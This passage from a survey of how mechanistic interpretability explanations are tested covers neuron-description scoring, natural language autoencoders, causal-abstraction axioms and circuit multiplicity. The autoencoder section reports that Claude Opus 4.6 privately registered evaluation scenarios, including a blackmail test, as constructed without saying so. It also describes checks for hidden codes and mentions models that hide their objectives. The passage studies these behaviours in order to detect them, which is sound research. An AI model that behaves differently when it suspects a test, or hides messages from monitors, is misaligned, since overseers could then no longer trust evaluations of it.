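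Gao's proposed tests still judge explanations by the model's outputs. For features, Gao would explain when each one activates, use the explanation to simulate its activations, and replace the real activations in the model with the simulated ones. The explanation passes if the model performs as well as before, so the simulated activations need only be accurate enough to preserve performance. For circuits, Gao suggests causal scrubbing or something stricter.

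Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised, so the field has to make progress on weaker ones. It has made some progress on these. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to account for one simple behaviour, and it did not explain the MLPs. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they did this by training new models with sparse connections, which is easier than explaining an existing model.

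One reader commented on the post that full understanding is unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person could hold it all in mind. Even a complete answer to a single question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Gao concedes that the goal may be impossible but defends it as a big gamble that would be very valuable if it succeeded.

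### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, turned activation prediction into an automatic test. They gave GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. A model that saw the description but not the activations then predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a text. The closer these predictions were to the real activations, the higher the description scored.

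Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to words for family members. The simulating model will predict high activations on "mother" and low ones on "table". If the neuron also fires on "neighbour", the simulation will miss this and the score will fall, without anyone having to judge whether the description sounds plausible.

OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its descriptions, when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when the researchers changed the activation function of the model under study.

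*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audits the best results, the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the inputs that matched its description (precision 0.64), and the description covered half of the inputs on which the neuron fired (recall 0.50). Interventions on the neurons gave no evidence that they played the causal role the descriptions implied.

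A low score counts against a description of a neuron, but a high score does not show what the neuron does. Šekrst and Geld (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that Bills and colleagues recognised this. A description can score well by capturing something that merely correlates with the neuron's function, and it may then fail when the data change.

Researchers later applied automatic description to the features of sparse autoencoders, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). This still produces one label per feature, and somebody has to combine the labels to understand what the model is representing at a given moment.

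### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation vector at once. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. It uses two modified copies of the model under study and works as follows:

1. The model reads some text. Researchers record the activation vector h at one token, in a middle or late layer, and rescale it to length 1.
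2. The first copy, the *activation verbalizer*, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector. The vector itself takes the place of one of the words in the prompt. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, z.
3. The second copy, the *activation reconstructor*, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and produces a vector ĥ.
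4. The verbalizer receives a reward that is higher the closer ĥ is to h:

$$r = -\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$$

Suppose the activation h is (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from one description, the reward is −(0.04+0.04), or −0.08. If it produces (1, 0) from another, the reward is −(0.16+0.64), or −0.8. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that received higher rewards. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to turn descriptions into vectors closer to the original activations.

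This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving far from the style it learned from these summaries. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

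After the initial training, an NLA typically explains 30–40% of the variance in activations. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60–80%. The descriptions also became more informative, although some gains were small. For example, on one set of classification questions, answers based on the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% correct.

Some of the information in activations never appears in a model's answers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to identify an essay writer's native language, the period of a book or the age of a blogger. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model did better when it read natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself.

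Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. In the blackmail scenario, the model declined without mentioning a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across 16 evaluations, they sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated this belief. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced a suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts used for comparison, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

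Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. The measure rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was being tested and fell when they steered it away from that belief. Rewriting prompts to make them more realistic also tended to lower the measure. The researchers use it to compare situations, and do not interpret a rate of 20% as the model's own estimate of the chance that it is being tested.

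### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

If a description captures something the model uses, researchers should be able to change the model's behaviour in a matching way by editing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended with "rabbit". The NLA's description mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

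They rewrote the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the experimenters added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \hat h_{\text{mouse}} - \hat h_{\text{rabbit}}$$

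Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd or incoherent.

This is evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme, and that the description is accurate enough for experimenters to use it to change the rhyme. But the description is not an adequate substitute for the activation. When the experimenters replaced the activation entirely with the reconstruction from the edited text, Claude Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had located the model's planning.

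A second experiment addresses the further objection that adding a "mouse" vector might make the model say "mouse" whatever it was planning. The system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. The experimenters changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became more common than they did after steering with a random vector, even though the edit did not name an answer. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the experimenters had difficulty reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

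### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. They imagine an NLA explanation which says that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents a decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right vector. In that case, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a false one that the state represents an estimate of the reader's social class, would not change the score. If the added claim does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score when it moves the vector closer to the target, whether or not it is true. An intervention could distinguish these descriptions, because only the one about softening bad news predicts that suppressing the state will make the model blunter.

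They accept that the rabbit experiment worked but deny that it supports the score. The word "mouse" led the reconstructor to a different region of the activation space, and a misleading word that led to the same region would have scored just as well. The evidence that the state affects the rhyme was the model's output after steering.

The objection is more damaging to NLAs than to explanatory faithfulness. A verbalizer has already seen the activation it describes, so its text only has to preserve information. An account in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense has to compute each layer's activations from the input, so it must include what a state does in order to get the next layer right. It can still be wrong about what depends on what, as the account with the 2(b−a) term was, but there are more chances to detect a mistake. NLAs describe a state at one point and cannot currently reveal the algorithm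 that connects one state to the next. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a version that would describe what happens between two layers.

Evidence from existing NLAs supports much of the criticism. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from an NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one. Reconstruction scored 0.84 overall, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it depended detectably on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it relies on the gist.

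Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked descriptions against the text the model had been reading. For all four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions. Readers could still use the descriptions to answer classification questions with 79–86% accuracy. The check covers only the text, so some unsupported claims may be true of the model's internal state. But when Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a substantial but roughly constant rate.

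A true and useful description can also fail to increase the reward. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities. The remaining two are opposites and average to zero, so any guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2, as it would with no description. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures of the descriptions' usefulness improved early in training, but that some then declined while reconstruction kept improving.

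### The safeguards and their limits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat a good reconstruction as proof that a description is true. They read descriptions for general themes, which are more often accurate than specific details, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They also deleted individual claims to test whether the reconstructor could be used to check facts. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Šekrst and Geld add that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test did not cover claims about what the model was doing.

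The main safeguard is to treat each description as a hypothesis and check it another way. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, NLA descriptions suggested that it had represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it switched languages. The researchers then looked for a cause in the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language.

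To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing used another model during the last 50 rounds of training to reward claims it could verify and penalise those it could show to be false. Accuracy rose substantially, but when they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. This method can correct an invented quotation but not a claim about the model's intentions, because such a claim cannot be checked against the text.

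Šekrst and Geld think the safeguards are least available in the cases where people most need them. A researcher can look for the cause of a language switch in the training data, but there is no comparable record for a model that hides its objectives. The tests of evaluation awareness show only that some state differs between evaluations and ordinary use. That state might represent a belief about being tested, artificial wording, or the format of a benchmark.

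They propose that NLA reports separate claims that identify a state from claims about its role, and give the error rate for claims that people can check. A claim about a state's role should pass an intervention test before anyone relies on it in an audit. The rabbit experiment suggests an easy test, in which researchers edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does not, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. A failure at this second step would be harder to interpret, because some features predict well but steer badly.

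## Standards that ask for both

Some researchers require an account to pass both kinds of test, because they think neither is enough alone. Others treat the tests as evidence for different claims, or argue that nobody can study mechanism and behaviour separately.

### Four axioms for a mechanistic account

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) give the most exact version in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They borrow from abstract interpretation, a method of analysing computer programs that replaces exact values with simpler descriptions, such as "positive" for 7. They divide the network into a series of components and require the account to have one step for each. An abstraction function, α, translates activations into the account's terms, and a concretisation function, γ, translates those terms back into activations.

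Two of the axioms require the account to reproduce intermediate results. The other two require that researchers can replace parts of the network with the account's steps without changing the output.

| | Run the account from the input | Run one step from the network's own previous state |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare with the network's activations** | Prefix equivalence: α(hᵢ) = sᵢ | Component equivalence: α(hᵢ) = gᵢ(α(hᵢ₋₁)) |
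| **Substitute the result and compare outputs** | Prefix replaceability: Fᵢ(γ(sᵢ)) = f(x) | Component replaceability: Fᵢ(γ(gᵢ(α(hᵢ₋₁)))) = f(x) |

Here hᵢ is the network's activation after component i, gᵢ is the account's step i, and sᵢ is the value the account reaches after running its own first i steps. Fᵢ is the rest of the network after component i, and f(x) is the normal output. The translations α and γ can differ between components. An account satisfies an axiom with error ε if the equation fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

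The left-hand column matters because errors can build up from step to step. If each of ten steps is wrong 1% of the time when it starts from a correct state, the whole account could be wrong up to 10% of the time.

Palumbo and colleagues object that the usual tests of causal abstraction never check the intermediate results directly. But the wrong account of the network that adds four numbers passes all of their own axioms with no errors, because its mistake shows only when somebody changes a value in the network. Researchers therefore need both the axioms and the causal tests, which Palumbo and colleagues describe as complementary.

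### Scoring two accounts of a logic solver

The main case study used a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause of a formula. For example, "(p or q) and (q or not r)" is satisfiable because it holds when p is true and q and r are false. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments. The transformer classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

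The first layer appeared to turn the formula into a list of clauses. In the second, 34 MLP neurons responded to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and strong activity in any one of them was enough to produce the answer "satisfiable". On the proposed account, the network therefore checks the possible assignments and outputs "satisfiable" if at least one works.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, neuron 29 is active whenever the assignment false, true, true, false, false satisfies the formula. The detailed one adds that the neuron stays inactive if either of two other assignments also satisfies the formula. They derived these exceptions with decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions learned from data.

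| Share of formulas on which the account fails | Simple account | Detailed account |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the wrong set of active neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Substituting its prediction changes the output | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The detailed account does better on activations but worse on outputs. The activation test is strict, since one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure. If the mistakes were independent, an error rate of about 0.6% per neuron would produce the 18.2% failure rate.

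The simple account's low output error mainly shows that the account and the network both solve 2-SAT. The account's descriptions together cover all 32 assignments, so it classifies every formula correctly and disagrees with the network only when the network makes a mistake, which is rare. The detailed account's exceptions describe the neurons better but make it miss some satisfiable formulas.

Both output scores also depend on how the researchers translated the account back into activations. They counted any activation above 0.5 as active, but set each active neuron to 2 in the translation. Without this boost, substitution changed the output on 13.5% of formulas for the simple account and 24.9% for the detailed one. The researchers suggest that the network sometimes adds up moderate activity from several neurons, which a yes-or-no description leaves out.

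To check whether the left-hand column of axioms adds anything, they introduced random errors into the account's reading of 1% of clauses. The second step's error stayed at 18.2% when that step started from the network's own state, but rose to 21.2% when the account ran from the input.

### From information to organisation

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, do not define a passing score. They separate four claims that researchers often run together, and say what evidence each one needs:

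1. **The information is present.** Somebody can read it from the activations.
2. **The network uses it.** Removing or changing the information alters later activations or behaviour as expected.
3. **A part has a definite role.** Interventions support one account of what the part does over its rivals.
4. **The roles fit into an organisation.** Further interventions show how the parts depend on one another.

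Researchers should also treat their choice of unit, such as a neuron or a feature, as a hypothesis, and check how much the result depends on the method of measurement. They should then repeat the process across conditions and models to see which parts of the explanation stay the same. A single study may cover only some of these steps.

Researchers can easily mistake the presence of information in a model for its use. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports on three models whose decisions changed when the prompt contained a certain cue. Researchers could locate and recover information related to the cue in the models, but none of their measures of its use held up under the relevant control. A reconstruction score was highest in an early layer, close to the cue's own words, which shows where the cue is encoded most literally rather than where the model uses it.

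Hu and colleagues illustrate organisation with an example from neuroscience. During the delay in which a mouse prepares a movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts that movement. The activity soon recovered when experimenters briefly silenced one half, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay ended. This suggests that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one half would not have shown.

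### When other parts compensate

They illustrate the difference between mattering and having a definite role with self-repair, in which later parts of a network partly compensate for a part that researchers have removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this after ablating whole attention layers and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied it for single attention heads.

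Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, the score that a model converts into a probability. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, changes elsewhere in the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this compensation for many late-layer heads across several models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. They ask whether a head is irrelevant or still important when the network fully compensates for its removal.

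Measuring the output after removing a head doesn't show which other parts compensate, or how. If a head adds 1 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3, a later part might always cancel 70% of whatever the head contributes, or a backup part might do nothing until the head is removed and then add 0.7.

| Head's contribution | Total with a counterweight | Total with a backup |
|---|---|---|
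| 1 (normal) | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 0.7 |

Removing the head lowers the total by 0.3 whether the later part is a counterweight or a backup. Halving the head's contribution lowers the total by 0.15 with a counterweight and by 0.5 with a backup. Researchers could also distinguish the two by looking at the later part before removing anything, because only a counterweight is already active.

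Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran a graded test of this kind on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually moved these neurons' activations towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the verdict.

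Those contributions mostly changed linearly with the strength of the intervention, as the counterweight account predicts. Of 81 later neurons and directions that the main neurons could affect, 52 reliably opposed them and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted to the responses at three intervention strengths predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each part's range. So on this task, much of what looks like repair is opposition that was present before the intervention and disappears when its target is removed. The study covers one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues selected parts associated with words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

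### Behaviour as evidence about mechanisms

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading". In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Researchers must describe the phenomenon before they can look for its mechanism, and in a language model the phenomenon is usually a behaviour.

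Behaviour also helps to narrow down the possible mechanisms. Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and patterns of failure as well as average success on a task. For example, if a model works out the last digit and the rough size of a sum separately, some of its wrong answers should have the right last digit but be off by ten. A model that carries digits in the usual way would make different mistakes. Researchers could look for this pattern before they examine the model's internals.

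This is a good argument for using both sources of evidence, but it does not imply that every account must pass both tests. Williams and colleagues also deny that a network has one true division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Someone who wants to control outputs might choose a different account from someone who wants to detect deception. That is hard to reconcile with explanatory faithfulness, according to which there is a single ideal explanation to extract.

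### Can internal tests identify a belief?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) give behaviour a larger role, arguing that current internal methods are too fragile to show whether language models have beliefs, desires or intentions.

Researchers looking for a model's beliefs often train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether the input is true. One probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on sentences containing "not", so it had not found a general representation of truth. A probe's results also depend on the categories the researcher chooses. In a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, labelling squares "black" and "white" gives very different results from labelling them "mine" and "yours".

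Their main objection is that a successful probe may not have found a *belief*. People sometimes accept a claim, treating it as good enough to act on, without believing it. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays more stable across contexts. Either could guide a model's answers and produce activations that a probe labels "true". To distinguish them, researchers have to change the stakes and the evidence and see what the model does.

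Friedman and Duede want researchers to study behaviour across conversations that differ in the prompt, the available tools, the earlier conversation, and the model's training or instructions. They also call for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. In one study they cite, language models' stated opinions and choices both shifted after the models read or debated relevant material. Knowing about such shifts is useful to anyone deploying a model, whether or not the model has beliefs.

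The objection is strongest against probes, which show only that information is present, and weaker against interventions, which can show how a model uses a state. Behavioural evidence is also ambiguous, since a model may act differently when it detects a test. Friedman and Duede acknowledge this problem but do not solve it. They also accept that internal research can produce important results, though they doubt that it is the largest part of the answer.

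An experiment based on their example could raise the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, and record both the model's answers and the internal state that supposedly represents its belief. If the answers changed but the state did not, that would count against the idea that the state alone determines what the model treats as true. Researchers would need both measurements to detect this.

### What the combined standard costs

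Checking the four axioms takes little work, because researchers just count failures on test inputs. Producing an account to check is much harder, because the axioms require a step for every component and translations in both directions. The case studies used networks with one or two layers. Palumbo and colleagues did not fully test a well-known account of how GPT-2 Small identifies the right name in a sentence, because the account does not specify how the model combines information from heads that do the same job.

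Networks with parallel parts are harder still to check. If two parts carry the same information, replacing one with a faulty step may change nothing because the other still supplies that information. Replacing parts in every possible combination would address this, but 25 parts have more than 33 million combinations. Palumbo and colleagues propose an axiom along these lines and say that nobody can check it efficiently in its current form.

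Interventions on large models are also laborious. Šekrst and Geld say that the Dallas example took a great deal of human effort for a single prompt and also required training the transcoder. They conclude that the approach is valid in theory but does not scale.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues applied their axioms to an earlier account of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. When they rounded one set of intermediate values to one decimal place, the account failed the activation test completely. When they instead treated values with the same effect on all later computation as equal, it matched on every test input. This looser rule in effect tests outputs again, and they warn that it limits what the test can show about internal behaviour.

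The choice of translation can matter just as much. "Add, then double" passes all four axioms on the double-first network if α takes half the sum of the two intermediate values and γ sets both of them to the account's sum. On inputs of 1 and 3, the network's intermediate values are 2 and 6. α turns these into 4, then γ sets both values to 4, and these still add up to the correct output of 8. Requiring both tests therefore does not settle whether such a coarse account is good enough.

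### When the two tests disagree

The axioms provide a formal rule for cases where the measures favour different accounts. An account must satisfy all four axioms within the same error bound, so accounts are ranked by their largest error. By that rule, the detailed account of the 2-SAT network is better, with a largest error of 18.2% against 30.9% for the other account, even though its output error is higher. But the rule treats errors about neurons and errors about the output as equally serious, which may not suit the researcher's purpose.

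Hu and colleagues offer a way to investigate accounts that meet one standard but not the other. If an account predicts activations but changing them has no effect on the output, the network may not use the information they carry, or other parts may be compensating. Graded changes, or changes to several parts at once, can help separate these explanations. If an account gets the outputs right but the activations wrong, researchers can alter the activity it fails to predict and see whether the output changes.

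Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that researchers should limit their claims to what the evidence supports. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that this intervention works under the tested conditions. Neither result alone shows that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

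On this approach, researchers can keep both accounts of the 2-SAT network but use them to support different claims. A researcher who wants to predict when neuron 29 is active should use the detailed account. The simple account predicts the network's answers better, but so would any program that solves 2-SAT correctly.

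## Can different mechanisms pass the same behavioural test?

You can't tell which steps a network takes from its answers alone, so supporters of the output standard use interventions to rule out wrong accounts. Several accounts often still pass, and a further test on activations could help distinguish them. Supporters of the two standards disagree about how much it matters that more than one account passes.

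### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough for a computer to check huge numbers of candidate explanations. The main example has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and otherwise 0. Several combinations of simpler operations produce XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". An explanation must identify which operations the network uses and which neurons perform them.

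The researchers first ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logical operation, by splitting its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. A labelling counted as valid if each neuron's label followed from the labels in the layer before. The circuits had 45,543 valid labellings in total, an average of about 536 each.

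A simpler network shows how one circuit can have two labellings. It computes p = 2a+b and q = a+2b, then returns 1 if p+q is 3 and 0 if p+q is 0 or 6.

| a, b | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose we count p as true above 0.5 and q as true above 2.5. Then p means "a or b", q means "a and b", and the network returns 1 when p is true and q is not. We could also swap the thresholds, so that p means "a and b" and q means "a or b". Both labellings fit every activation and output in the table.

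Swaps rule out both labellings. If we copy p from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1), p+q is 3 and the network returns 1, but the first labelling predicts 0. Copying p from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) also gives 1, but the second labelling predicts 0.

In a second search, Méloux and colleagues used swaps to look for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps of two XOR algorithms with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Trying more algorithms might have produced more matches, since they counted 56 ways of writing XOR that a network of this depth could use.

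Not all of these explanations are rivals in the ordinary sense. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. So if one layer passes a value unchanged to the next, two explanations that differ only in which of those layers holds the value count as incompatible. But two different algorithms also passed the test, so not all of the incompatibility comes from differences in location.

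The problem grew with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four functions.

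They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that performed their part of the task perfectly. Nobody could enumerate the circuits in the earlier layers, but any valid circuit there could connect to any of the 3,209.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, and they leave open whether one is needed. Having several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control a network, but narrowing them to one requires stricter criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. One proposal is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for any it leaves out.

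### Different circuits in language models

Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a model can contain several circuits that share few connections but reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. If the model's answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, the small remaining difference does not change the answer.

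It is less clear whether such circuits are different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. Varying the inputs for the same task produced circuits with different parts, but these circuits could replace one another. On this reading, the search method returns different samples of one mechanism.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices that an analyst has to make and finds that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable. This does not contradict the previous study, which varied the inputs rather than the analysis. But it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to cite a circuit as evidence to a regulator, because another competent analyst might have submitted a different one.

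How often alternative circuits occur may depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The argument about margins implies the opposite, since a larger margin should let more circuits pass. But that argument is about all the circuits in a model, and the study covered only small groups of neurons.

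Two interpretations of a circuit can both be right if they differ only in their level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that choosing a different level of detail gives a different interpretation.

### Any algorithm fits if the alignment is flexible enough

In a swap test, researchers usually align an algorithm's variables only with particular neurons or, in distributed alignment search (DAS), with directions in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this limit, when an alignment can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

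1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as one can with texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from actual runs, which are the ones researchers normally make. Sutter and colleagues think the conditions are reasonable for language models, although the second and third can fail in some settings.

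Suppose a network computes a+b+c by adding b and c first, but someone claims that it adds a and b first. With a base input of (1, 3, 5) and a source input of (4, 5, 6), the claim implies that replacing the base's a+b with the source's will give 9+5 = 14. A flexible alignment can implement this swap by loading the network's activations for another input whose answer is 14, such as (2, 5, 7). The network then returns 14 as predicted, but the alignment, not the network, did the claimed addition. The second condition ensures that the alignment can identify the inputs from their activations, and the third ensures that there are activations that produce the required answer.

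Sutter and colleagues then tried this in practice, using small reversible neural networks as flexible alignments. On a version of the task with two pairs of shapes, they reached an IIA of over 80% for an untrained network with random weights. They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The model should continue with "Juana". Only the two larger models learned to do this, but a flexible alignment gave a perfect score for untrained models of every size.

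An untrained model does not solve the task, so these results go beyond the theorem. They show that an alignment can score perfectly on swaps even when the model completely lacks the ability that the algorithm is supposed to explain. By contrast, linear alignments for the largest model approached a perfect score only as the model learned the task.

The flexible alignments had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a perfect alignment exists, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs.

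A restricted alignment may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way, but an unrestricted one makes the test meaningless. For example, some small networks trained to repeat a sequence store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so no single direction corresponds to "the symbol in third place". Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear alignments if they have reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, and otherwise to weigh an alignment's accuracy against its complexity.

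In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to an old worry in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if implementation is defined loosely enough. Geiger and colleagues see a benefit in the new version, because people can use even a strange alignment to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. Someone who wants to explain only one fixed behaviour cannot reasonably expect much more.

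People usually want an explanation to help with cases they have not seen. Geiger and colleagues describe a system that compares two pairs of objects. It computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer from all four objects. It never computes whether the second pair matches, though an outsider can infer this by checking whether the two computed values agree. With a flexible alignment, the system therefore implements the algorithm that checks each pair in turn.

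A child who has really learned to check each pair should still succeed when the second pair changes from faces to arrows. We have less reason to expect this of the system that computes the final answer directly. Geiger and colleagues therefore favour alignments that use "vehicles native to how the system works", and suggest this as a reason to prefer linear alignments.

This is a good reply, but it means that swaps are not enough by themselves. Researchers also need either an assumption about how the network stores information or a test on new inputs. Supporters of the activation standard can fairly point out that such an assumption is a claim about activations.

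### States the network never reaches by itself

Even a simple alignment can mislead if a swap puts the network into an unnatural state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can change the output as if a feature had changed, but through a "dormant parallel pathway" that the model does not normally use.

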